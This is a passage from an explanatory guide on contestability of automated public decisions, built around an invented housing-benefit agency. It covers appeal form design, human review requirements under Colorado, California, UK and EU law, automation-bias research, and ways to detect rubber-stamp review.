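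Organisations worry that people who learn which details change a result will fake those details. Stewart answers that 50 tests are too few to map a complicated model, and that American housing groups have sent matched pairs of testers to landlords since 1968 without the abuse that critics predicted. The comparison is limited because those testers do not want the flat. Fifty tests are also plenty for finding a single cut-off, since a person who halves the range each time can locate one among 1,000 possible values in ten tries.

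Disclosing how a system decides could help people cheat it. This risk hardly matters for housing benefit, because the income limit is public and the agency can check payslips, but it matters a great deal for software that looks for fraud. For such software, Stewart would have a licensed representative examine the system for the affected person, or delay access until the information is no longer useful to a fraudster. Huang and Grote also worry that people who are already well off will be best placed to exploit what they learn. Organisations can cheat too, by running a better version of the software during tests, so Stewart would let regulators carry out unannounced checks.

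Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse the tenant's letter, because the letter contains facts about her and nothing about how the model weighs them. Reruns reveal more. With enough of them, someone could copy the model or infer other people's data, so Huang and Grote accept a limit. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Freiesleben and colleagues go further and question whether an organisation should automate a decision at all if it cannot give people what they need to challenge it.

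People may still receive more information than they can use. Stewart proposes running a standard set of tests automatically on request, with a plain-language summary, so that nobody has to design their own. Case workers would help with harder files, though Huang and Grote do not specify the cost. Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, would add more information, including why the designers chose particular data and what harm that choice might do. A tenant trying to save her rent money does not need this in the letter, but her adviser might if the payroll register turns out to mix up people with similar names. The agency can therefore publish it online and print the web address at the bottom of the letter.

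## Build the form and channel through which people object

In its letter, the agency asks the tenant to say if the bakery wages are not hers. Whether she succeeds depends on many small choices, such as whether the form has a box for "not my wages" and whether her sister may fill it in. *Designing for Contestation* uses Australian administrative law to list questions for designers, including who may object, which parts of a decision they may dispute and what a successful objection can change.

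### Start from the letter

An objection should start where the person learns of the decision. The letter can include a link and a phone number that lead to the tenant's case, so she doesn't have to find a reference number or describe the decision. The form should show the disputed entry, "January wages of 1,900 euros, Hartmann Bakery", beside a button marked "These are not my wages".

Repeating the reason is useful because people miss it. Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023), in *AppealMod*, built an appeals form for people banned from a community on the discussion site Reddit. In the pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed it said they didn't know why the moderators had banned them, even though the ban message gave a reason. The researchers then made people copy the reason from that message into the form. An agency can fill it in for them.

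In four of the pilot's 88 cases, a faulty tool had left the reason out of the message. The researchers changed the system so that appeals against messages without a reason went directly to a moderator. The housing-benefit agency needs a similar rule, because a tenant can't dispute a fact that was left out of the letter.

### Who may file

Many people won't object without help. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes interviews with 44 people involved in housing assistance in the urban north-eastern United States and rural South India. The interviewees included applicants, staff, and intermediaries such as lawyers and social workers. The researchers chose cases without algorithms to learn how people already deal with refusals.

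Applicants needed to know why they had been refused, but they usually had other problems too. Some were afraid to object or lacked legal knowledge. Others could not speak in a way that persuaded officials, and in India officials might ignore them. Applicants benefited from an intermediary who supported them throughout, made objecting feel safer, helped write the appeal and pressed for an answer. In the US, many applicants didn't know whom to call. This was less of a problem in rural India, where charity workers went from door to door.

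*The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal, 2024) makes a related argument about two scandals. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts from averaged income data, and the Dutch authorities wrongly accused up to 26,000 people of childcare-benefit fraud. The people affected often had low incomes and, in the Dutch case, sometimes insecure citizenship. Collins and colleagues think this made them less likely to challenge the government and less confident that they could afford a legal case. Neither work measures how many people each obstacle stops from objecting.

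The agency's form should ask "Would you like an adviser to call you?" and pass the tenant's number to one if she says yes. This is more useful than printing a list of phone numbers, though someone has to pay for the advisers. A relative or adviser should also be able to file the objection immediately, and the tenant can confirm it afterwards by phone or text. To limit fraud, the agency should not let a representative change the bank account that receives the benefit.

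Groups need a way to object too. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook suspended Native American users with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes for breaking its "real name" rule. Many appealed, but Facebook changed the system that flagged such names only after the community went to the press. If a tenants' union finds that several people have someone else's wages on file, it should be able to object to the payroll match itself. The agency would then have to search for other files with the same fault.

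### Tick boxes, free text and evidence

Fixed grounds, such as "wrong person" or "wrong amount", are quick to choose and show people what counts as an objection. They also let the agency send each case to someone who can deal with it. But people's complaints don't always fit these grounds. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) analysed appeals against content moderation and found that people objected to the decision itself, but also to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system.

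The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *User Appeals* warns that people may use a free-text box to send important information to a channel that isn't set up to handle it, which can make the company legally liable, and that some will use the box to abuse staff. For the agency, the greater danger is that a tenant writes "they are evicting me on Friday" and nobody reads it until the following week.

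It seems best for the form to list three or four grounds based on the facts in the letter, followed by "something else" and an optional text box. Suchman's work suggests that no set of categories covers every situation, so "something else" should count as a full objection. Answering "yes" to a separate question, "Could you lose your home or run out of money for food?", should alert an official the same day.

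People should be able to send a photo of a payslip from their phone, or add it later. A missing document may delay the decision on an objection, but it shouldn't stop the agency from accepting the objection. The form therefore shouldn't require people to upload a document before they can continue.

### The cost of a five-minute form

Atreja and colleagues measured how a longer form affects appeals. From April to August 2022, they randomised 880 users who appealed bans from r/pics, a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. Messages from 438 users went straight to the volunteer moderators as usual. The other 442 received an automated reply asking them to complete a web form before a moderator would see their appeal. They had to describe the rule that led to the ban, explain their behaviour, say whether they would act differently in future, and pick the acceptable comments from a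 list of five.

Only 131 of the 442 (30%) finished the form, although those who did typically took under five minutes. Moderators granted 42 appeals in this group and 48 in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the form mainly discouraged people with weak or insincere appeals.

Some evidence supports this. Only 8.7% of people whose first message was abusive completed the form, compared with 32.7% of the rest. People whose first message resembled previously successful appeals were also more likely to complete it.

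Still, 259 of the 311 people who gave up had written nothing that the software classified as abusive. The comparison of 42 with 48 is also imprecise. A rough 95% interval for the form's effect on the success rate runs from an increase of 2.5 percentage points to a decrease of 5.5. Only 11% of appeals in the control group succeeded, so a decrease of 5.5 points would mean that about half of the people who would have won without the form did not win with it.

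The experiment also cannot show how many people had been banned by mistake. A granted appeal meant that a moderator was willing to let the person back, often because the person showed remorse and knew the rules. Someone who had broken no rule would have struggled to say how they would behave differently next time.

A benefits agency shouldn't copy this form, because the tenant may lose her home, whereas a user banned from r/pics can still look at the pictures. If a longer form discouraged 30 of the 120 wrongly stopped households that objected in the earlier example, the harm would come to 80,400 euros a year. The agency should ask only what it needs to restart the payment, and leave other questions until it has sent the money.

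### Phone calls, deadlines and receipts

People who have no computer or little confidence in writing should be able to object by phone, by post or at a counter. An official who takes an objection by phone should type it in and read it back so that the tenant can correct it. An interpreter's version should be read back in the same way. The Reddit form was only in English, and Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that people with another first language may have been more likely to give up, though they did not collect the data to check. Translating the decision letter helps little if the tenant must answer in a language she can't write.

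Software can receive an objection at any hour, but people also need to be able to reach a person. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) studied people, including activists and sex educators, whose posts or accounts Instagram and TikTok had removed, and found loopholes in the platforms' automated appeals that left room for discrimination.

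The model letter gives the tenant six weeks to reply. A deadline helps the agency plan its work and close old cases, but people miss deadlines because they are in hospital or the letter went to an old address. The agency should accept a late objection from anyone with a reasonable excuse. It should correct a false record whenever someone reports it, because a record that lists another woman's wages as the tenant's is still wrong after six weeks. A tenant who objects late might reasonably lose the automatic restart of payments.

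People also need to know that their objection has arrived. On Reddit, moderators answered only 60% of the appeals that reached them in the usual way. The experimental system twice lost access to people's completed forms for a few hours, and moderators later asked for a message telling users about such faults.

A good receipt repeats what the agency has recorded and gives a date for the next step. For the tenant it might read: "On 3 March you told us that you have never worked for Hartmann Bakery. We will pay your benefit on 8 March as usual. We are checking with the bakery and will decide by 28 April." A status page can then show each step that an official has completed, since she learns nothing from seeing "In progress" for eight weeks.

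### Whether people find the process fair

In a large online experiment on content moderation, Vaccaro and colleagues compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of them made participants see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. But the cases were hypothetical, and nothing the participants wrote could change the outcome.

Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a different result. They recruited 279 people online to read about Kim, a fictional customer whom a bank had refused a loan, and analysed the answers of the 267 who remained after attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to 24 versions of the story, which varied in four ways:

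- Kim either received an explanation of the refusal or did not.
- The software either decided alone or passed cases it was unsure about to an employee.
- Kim had no appeal, could object and send new information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide again on the same information.
- The loan was for a house or a holiday.

Participants then rated the fairness of the information Kim received and the fairness of the procedure, each on several questions. Explanations improved the ratings of the information, accounting for about 22% of the variation left after removing the effects of the other factors (partial eta squared of 0.22). The option to appeal improved the ratings of the procedure, with a partial eta squared of 0.14. Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness better than ratings of the information did.

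The two experiments' findings may differ because participants knew different things about the outcome of the appeal. Kim could appeal, but the story ended before anyone decided the appeal. Participants in the content moderation experiment wrote an appeal, without success. If so, offering an appeal may make a process seem fairer until people find that it changes nothing. That would fit the survey experiment *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation*, which covered 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. In both countries, users most consistently saw moderation as legitimate when its outcome matched what they wanted.

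Evidence is mixed on who should review an objection and on whether human involvement makes decisions seem fairer. Drawing on older psychological work, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, report that people see a review as less fair if the original decision-maker does it, and that slow or costly procedures also seem unfair. But participants in the study about Kim rated the two kinds of appeal about equally. It also didn't matter to them whether an employee had checked the uncertain cases in the first place, and a Bayesian analysis found the data about seven times as likely if such checks had no effect. In a follow-up study in her 2025 dissertation, however, Yurrita Semperena found that human intervention did make decisions seem fairer.

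*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people may also prefer human reviewers because they expect a person to be easier to influence than software. In the paper's online study, the preference was stronger among people who wanted more control over their lives in general.

None of these experiments shows whether an appeal leads to a correct decision. The researchers never specified, for example, whether the bank was right to refuse Kim. Satisfaction ratings can also be misleading. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020) found that control settings made social media users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. An agency could presumably get good ratings for an objection form even if nobody read the objections. It should ask people whether the form was easy to use,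 and check separately whether they got the money they were owed.

### Let officials question the output while they work

The official who approves a list of proposed stops also needs a way to question it, ideally before a stop affects the tenant. Mulligan and colleagues discuss such tools for professionals, including lawyers who use software to find relevant documents for a lawsuit. They argue that questioning an output should be part of ordinary work with the system, and that professionals should set thresholds themselves instead of accepting a default they may never see.

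Their main design example comes from Hirsch and colleagues, who in 2017 described software that assesses psychotherapists and helps train them. Managers could misuse it as a crude test of their staff, harming both therapists and patients. Hirsch and colleagues proposed introducing the software in stages with expert users who could give feedback. They wanted users to be able to trace an overall score back to the separate predictions behind it, ask questions, and record their disagreement. They also wanted the system to monitor itself for harm to vulnerable groups.

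At the housing-benefit agency, an official could click on the score of 0.83 and see that most of it came from the bakery wages. A second click would show that the payroll register had matched the tenant by name and the date of birth was missing. A "possible wrong person" button would take her off the list of stops and send the file for checking. If officials pressed it for thirty files in a month, a supervisor would have good reason to suspend the whole match.

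Questioning the output must take no more effort than approving it. If approval takes one click and disagreement requires a written report, officials with hundreds of files will usually approve. A short reason, chosen from a list or typed, is enough to begin with. The agency should keep these reasons with the tenant's file, so that whoever handles her objection learns that a colleague already doubted the match.

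Mulligan and colleagues describe contestable design as "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques", and note that research has not established whether explanations help professionals decide correctly. An agency should therefore test the screen with cases whose correct answers it knows, including a few wrong matches, and count how many of these errors officials catch.

### Appeals written with AI

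A tenant can now photograph her letter, and a chatbot will draft an objection in seconds. It is much less clear how many people do this and how often they win. The Reddit experiment ended three months before ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't measure either. In that experiment, Atreja and colleagues asked open questions partly because regret is harder to fake in one's own words than with a tick box. That safeguard is now weaker, because a chatbot can write a convincing paragraph of regret for anyone. Even in 2022, one moderator worried that people would work out which answers an automated process would accept.

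A chatbot can help someone who can't write a persuasive letter, which may reduce the advantage of educated claimants. It can also translate. It can't phone the agency every week for the tenant unless she has set up an agent to do so, and it may not ease her fear of angering officials. It may also add details she never mentioned, which could later look like a false statement. The agency can reduce that risk by listing the facts it has taken from her letter and asking her to confirm them before an official relies on them.

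Refusing objections because they look AI-written would be a mistake. Who drafted the letter doesn't affect whether the wages belong to the tenant. Officials should ignore how well an objection is written and spend their time on facts they can check.

The volume of objections could still cause trouble. In the earlier example, 580 households objected, 120 of them wrongly stopped and 460 rightly stopped. Suppose AI help raises the share who object from 50% to 80% of the wrongly stopped households, and from 5% to 15% of the rightly stopped ones. The agency would then receive 1,572 objections, nearly three times as many as before, of which 192 would be valid and 1,380 would not.

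If payments continued through an eight-week review, the agency would lose about 773,000 euros to households that no longer qualify while preventing 515,000 euros of harm. If it could finish in four weeks, the loss would fall to 386,000 euros, and the policy would be worth keeping. To review far more cases in half the time, the agency would need to automate routine steps such as asking an employer for a date of birth. Lengthening the form would no longer discourage people who have a chatbot to fill it in, and would mostly burden those who don't.

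### Two routes at the agency

A reminder for a document the tenant has already sent is a grade 1 error and needs only a quick correction. The stopped payment is grade 3 and needs a fuller process, though it should be just as easy to start.

| Step | Wrong reminder | Stopped payment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A "I have already sent this" button in the message, or a phone call | A link in the letter that opens the case, a phone call, a reply by post or a visit |
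| Who can file | The tenant or anyone who helps her | The tenant, a relative or an adviser; a tenants' union can object to the payroll match itself |
| What to say | Nothing more | One tick, such as "These are not my wages", with optional free text and a question about urgent hardship |
| Evidence | None; software searches for the document | Optional, by photo or post, now or later |
| Deadline | None while the claim is open | Six weeks, with late objections accepted for good reason |
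| Immediate effect | The agency pauses further reminders and any penalty | The agency restarts the benefit and sends urgent cases to an official the same day |
| Receipt | "We have found your payslip. You don't need to do anything." | The recorded objection, the next payment date, a contact name and the date of the decision |
| If the problem remains | An official looks for the document within three working days | An official who did not approve the stop reviews the case, and the tenant can then appeal independently |

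The agency should also connect the two routes. If the software can't find the tenant's payslip and the missing document would stop her payment, her click on "I have already sent this" should also count as an objection to the stop. Otherwise she would have to notice that her payment was now at risk and object to the same mistake again.

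## Give the reviewer the means to reach a different answer

The tenant has ticked "These are not my wages", and her objection goes to an official who did not approve the stop. If this official sees the same screen as her colleague, with the same score of 0.83 and the same bakery wages, and has ten minutes before the next case, she will probably confirm the stop, however conscientious she is. Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information and time to reach a different result, and the agency has to provide all three deliberately.

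### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer must be able to restore the benefit herself. If she can only recommend restoring it, the department that stopped the payment still decides whether to correct its own mistake.

She also needs the original evidence. The bakery wages look like a fact on the agency's screen, so she needs to see the payroll register's entry, which has no date of birth. She should also have the tenant's statement and permission to phone the bakery. If she doesn't know that matching by name alone often produces errors, she may think the tenant's denial is a lie.

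If a careful review takes three hours, the 580 objections in the earlier example take 1,740 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time post. If chatbots help raise the number to 1,572, the agency needs about three posts. If it keeps only one, the reviewer has about an hour for each case.

Finally, the reviewer should be independent of the first decision. To reverse it, an official who approved it would have to admit a mistake, and a junior colleague would have to correct the boss. A small office can swap cases with another office.

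### When a human in the process takes a decision outside the law

In the EU, the UK and California, human involvement in the original decision can take it outside the special rules on automated decisions. This gives organisations a reason to put a person in the process while spending as little as possible on that person's work.

California's rules on automated decisions, as Zweifel-Keegan describes them, don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the software's output, weighs it alongside whatever else bears on the case, and has the power to settle or alter the result accordingly. Software used this way has not "substantially replaced" human judgement. When the rules do apply, a business must let people opt out of the software or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. There is an exception for hiring and admission decisions if the software only assesses ability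 to perform and does so without unlawful discrimination, so a rejected job applicant may get neither option.

The test in UK law is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data regulator, says in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* that a reviewer's involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. Reviewers should consider all the input data and other relevant factors, weigh up the recommendation, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

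The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related way around the law in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. When she asked how it had reached the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it supplied scores while the banks made the decisions. But according to the referring court, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, and the bank would have been unable to.

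Under the judgment, what usually happens after a low score matters more than job titles. If the housing-benefit agency's officials approve nearly every stop, their signatures are weak evidence that they made the decisions. The judgment does not settle how much attention a bank employee must pay before the lender no longer draws strongly on a score.

California legislators have proposed a stricter rule for discipline and dismissal. As introduced in 2026, SB 947 would stop employers relying solely on software for these decisions and require a person to check the software's output against other evidence. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025, gave examples of such evidence, including managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and peer reviews. Requiring other evidence seems better than asking whether a manager "considered" the output, because an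 employee can ask to see that evidence.

### Colorado's definition

Colorado lets the affected person request human review after an unfavourable decision. The act passed by the Colorado General Assembly defines this review in some detail, and the Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) added further detail.

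| What the reviewer needs | Colorado's act | Colorado's August draft | California's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To approve, modify or override the decision | Freedom from steering by senior managers, and protection from retaliation | To make or change the decision |
| Evidence | Relevant, available primary evidence | Also what the person sends in, if the software lacked important information | The output and any other relevant information |
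| Knowledge of the system | Its intended use, material limits, kinds of input and principal factors | Training in the information the software considers | How to interpret and use the output |
| Knowledge of the subject | Training to conduct the review | Expertise in proportion to the harm | Not specified |
| Independence | Must not default to the output | Not the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, where feasible | Not specified |
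| Time | Not specified | An answer within 45 days | Not specified |

The 45-day limit protects the person from waiting too long, but it doesn't set a minimum time for the reviewer to spend on the file. An organisation could let a request sit for 44 days and then deal with it in two minutes.

The draft also asks the reviewer to work out what sort of review could change the result. If the software malfunctioned, the organisation may fix it and run it again. If the software lacked a relevant fact or the case was unusual, the reviewer should look at the person's new evidence. In the draft's example, a landlord refuses to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations of her rental agreement, though an investigation had cleared her of some of them. Rerunning the software would not change the result because it has no information about the investigation.

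Another example shows that the right can amount to little. A shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer checks only that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the threshold, without looking at the underlying evidence. If the score was wrong, the customer would have to discover that herself and use her separate right to correct the data.

### Proving that the review was real

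Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, the rules presume that a score or ranking materially influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

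In the rules' example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees an AI score. The rules still presume that the score influenced the decision. The manager can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't.

An employer can also point to a decision that went against the software. That is reasonable evidence in an honest organisation, but accepting it rewards managers who occasionally overrule the software just to have an example to show. The August draft had a similar weakness because it treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, even though a careful reviewer may rightly confirm a hundred decisions and a careless reviewer may reverse a correct one.

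The presumption settles only whether the act covers the decision. Staney adds that the rules are adopted but not yet final, that only the attorney general can enforce the act, and that organisations get 60 days to fix violations. A court has paused enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. For now, a person in Colorado whose review is rubber-stamped has little means of forcing a better one.

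### The dispute over the Colorado rules

Business groups objected to the cost and the timetable. Crenshaw, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The Chamber wanted staged deadlines if the state would not give companies twelve months. It listed human review among the obligations with the highest impact and asked that companies be allowed to correct isolated errors before they counted as violations. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also feared conflicts with existing laws.

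Some complaints were about only parts of the scheme. AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a letter from a lenders' trade association, credited the August draft with matching California's response times. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wanted companies to be able to run one central review office instead of a separate channel for each product. That seems sensible, since a central office may also be more independent.

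Much of the argument concerns the act's provision that people are entitled to human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the draft, whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on factors such as the harm, whether it can be reversed, the value of the evidence, the cost of the review and the size of the organisation. These factors resemble those in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The organisation must prove that a review would be unreasonable, and the draft presumes that review is reasonable where the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. SIFMA asked the state to limit "basic human need" to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to exclude lending.

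On the other side, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay urged the state to strengthen the rules. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, argued in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people need reasons specific to their decision and records of what the reviewer considered. The August draft already required a written justification, the times of the review and a list of the evidence available to the reviewer. Records of what the reviewer considered would add to this, because a list of available documents doesn't show that anyone read them.

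The Chamber is right that a cost estimate would have helped. At the invented agency, a three-hour review at 60 euros an hour costs 180 euros, so reviewing 580 objections costs 104,400 euros. If the reviewers recognise 100 of the 120 valid objections, they prevent 268,000 euros of harm. A small landlord who refuses six applicants a year would spend little on reviews but may have nobody independent to do them, and Colorado's act has no exemption for small organisations. Letting small landlords share an outside reviewer would help them more than another year's delay.

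### Do people correct the software?

All these laws assume that a well-placed person will notice when the software is wrong. Experiments give reasons for doubt.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose between equally qualified job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. However, the participants were not professional recruiters, and because the candidates were equally qualified, they could not tell from a single file that the AI had made a mistake.

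Expertise doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from a chatbot. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received correct advice. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, so a short course on the system's limits is unlikely to be enough for benefits officials.

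Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, where 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans. Very experienced readers got about 82% right when the supposed AI suggested the correct category and about 46% when it suggested a wrong one. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found more encouraging evidence in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They studied staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had also heard the caller's account and could look up other records, so they didn't depend on the score. The study is more relevant to the agency than an online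 exercise because the staff's decisions had real consequences, but it covers only one office.

People may also defer to advice in general, whether or not it comes from a machine. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three Dutch experiments that compared an algorithm's advice with the same advice from a human expert. It reports that participants did not defer more to the algorithm in any of them, including one with 1,345 civil servants. The agency should therefore protect its reviewer from the influence of a colleague's opinion as well as that of the score.

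### Ben Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Green also argued that these policies do harm, because requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and, when the system fails, lets the agency and the supplier blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, with public review before adoption.

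This is a serious problem for the official who approves the list of stops. It applies less to a reviewer who hears an objection, because the tenant has told the reviewer where to look. Checking whether this woman worked at this bakery is easier than finding one wrong match among hundreds of files. But Green's point about legitimacy still holds if the agency uses its appeals process as an excuse for keeping a bad payroll match. The agency should have to show that its reviewers catch errors, and stop using the match if they don't.

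### Working methods that make disagreement easier

One simple method is to hide the score until the reviewer has read the evidence and written down a provisional answer. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, so the method makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The task took them no longer.

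For the tenant, the reviewer's independence is worth that risk. The score of 0.83 is based largely on the disputed wages, so it gives the reviewer no separate evidence about whether the wages are hers. The reviewer can look at the score afterwards to find out what went wrong.

In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including making them wait for it or decide first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants tended to like the most effective designs least. An agency that chooses its review screen by staff preference may therefore end up with one that does less to stop reviewers from accepting wrong advice.

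A second reviewer helps only if he works separately from the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 9% of errors. But if the second reads the first one's conclusion before starting, or both trust the same faulty register, that figure may stay close to 30%. The reviewers should write their answers separately and then compare them. If they disagree, a third person can decide, or the agency can treat the disagreement as doubt and find in the tenant's favour.

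Written reasons should address the person's own evidence. Colorado's August draft required this and ruled out reciting the software's general logic. For example, "Hartmann Bakery confirmed on 12 March that its employee was born in 1988; you were born in 1971" would meet this requirement, but "The payroll register shows wages above the limit" would not.

The agency can fit these methods to the consequence grades:

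| Grade | Who reviews | Method | What software may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software first, then an official if the person is still unhappy | A direct check of the disputed fact | Decide, with an official available |
| 2 | An official new to the case | Read the objection before the score; give a short reason | Grant the objection, but not refuse it |
| 3 | A trained reviewer outside the original team | Write a provisional answer before seeing the score; a second reviewer checks refusals | Grant clear corrections and collect documents |
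| 4 | An independent appeal body, with a hearing | Two members write separate answers before they confer | Collect and translate documents |

### When the evidence is inconclusive

Sometimes the bakery has closed and nobody can establish who earned the wages. The reviewer still has to decide, so the agency should settle in advance who loses in such cases.

Let *q* be the chance that the tenant is entitled to the benefit. If the reviewer wrongly confirms the stop, the harm is 2,680 euros, as in the cost test. Suppose a wrongly restored benefit would run for twelve weeks until the next routine check. The agency would overpay 1,680 euros and never recover half of it, a loss of 840 euros. The reviewer should restore the benefit if

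*q* × 2,680 > (1 − *q*) × 840,

which is true whenever *q* is above about 24%. In the earlier example, about 21% of the people who object are right, so an objection alone falls just short. Even modest evidence in her favour, such as the missing date of birth, should be enough. If the reviewer required proof that the tenant was more likely right than wrong, she would refuse many households whose claims are worth paying on these figures. A legislature may set a different standard, and the agency would have to follow it.

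The agency can also get evidence that the tenant can't, so its letter doesn't ask her to prove anything about the bakery. Colorado's August draft similarly let a person's word establish that a fact was wrong if the organisation got the fact from someone else and had no documents to support it. The tenant's case would then depend on whether an entry with no date of birth counts as support. It shouldn't, because the entry shows only that someone with her name earned the money.

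### Software that prepares or decides the appeal

By late 2026, a good AI model could probably read the tenant's file, notice the missing date of birth and draft an email to the bakery faster than any official. Refusing that help would make people wait longer, but Sarra's warning about answering one automated decision with another still applies.

It seems reasonable to let software grant an objection when a direct check settles it. If the bakery's records give a different date of birth, the tenant gains nothing from waiting for an official to agree. But software should not refuse her objection because the dates match, since she may still have an explanation, such as a stolen identity, that it cannot investigate.

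Using AI to prepare a file for a human reviewer is harder to judge. An AI summary might leave out the tenant's statement that her sister has the same initials, and the reviewer would not know it was missing. So the reviewer should read the tenant's own words first and use the summary as an index to the documents. If the agency wants an AI model's opinion on the result, it can ask for one after the reviewer has decided and send any disagreement to a second person.

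Colorado is stricter. Its August draft rules barred automated decision-making technology from assisting in a human review, and Staney reports that the adopted rules keep a ban. The ban may not cover tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for human review, because the act doesn't count them as automated decision-making technology. On that reading, a reviewer could use a translation or a list of documents, but not a predicted outcome. Organisations may still rerun their software on corrected data, which the draft treated as reconsideration, separate from human review.

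### Signs of a rubber stamp

An agency can often tell from its own records when an official is approving proposals without checking them. At the invented agency, 8% of proposed stops are wrong and a careful official catches 70% of them, so a careful official should reject about 5.6% of proposals. An official who rejects none of the first 50 may still be careful, since about 6% of careful officials would do the same by chance. Only about 0.3% would reject none of the first 100.

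Suppose four officials each decide 400 proposals, which would include about 32 errors. A supervisor plants ten extra files with known errors in each official's list and removes them before the payment run.

| Official | Typical time per file | Proposals rejected | Files with identical reasons | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 minutes | 21 | 12% | 7 of 10 |
| B | 9 seconds | 1 | 99% | 0 of 10 |
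| C | 35 minutes | 2 | 96% | 1 of 10 |
| D | 6 minutes | 20 | 30% | 7 of 10 |

B is plainly approving the list without reading it. C's times look fine, but C may be leaving files open while doing something else, or reading them and then trusting the score anyway. D is quick and still finds the errors, so requiring half an hour per file would only slow D down.

Officials may also agree with nearly every proposal because nearly every proposal is right. If only 1% of the proposals were wrong, about 37% of careful officials would reject none of their first 100. The planted files are useful because they test whether an official can find an error when there is one. The supervisor should vary the planted errors, because if every planted file is missing a date of birth, officials will soon learn to look for that.

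Before disciplining B, the agency should check the workload it assigned. Reviewing 400 proposals at 40 minutes each takes about 267 hours. If the agency gave B a single morning to clear the list, the agency is responsible for the nine-second reviews.

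## Carry a reversal through records, payments and other organisations

The reviewer phones the bakery, learns that its employee has a different date of birth, and changes the tenant's status from "stopped" to "active". If her payments had continued during the review, there would be little else to do. But suppose the agency's letter had gone to an old address, so she objected after the deadline and lost the automatic restart of her payments. She has now gone twelve weeks without benefit. The agency's debt software has billed her for January's benefit and passed the bill to a collection firm, her landlord has gone to court over the rent, and a credit bureau lists an unpaid debt. Changing her status doesn't pay the missed benefit, withdraw the bill, stop the court case or correct her credit record.

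### Record what the decision sets off

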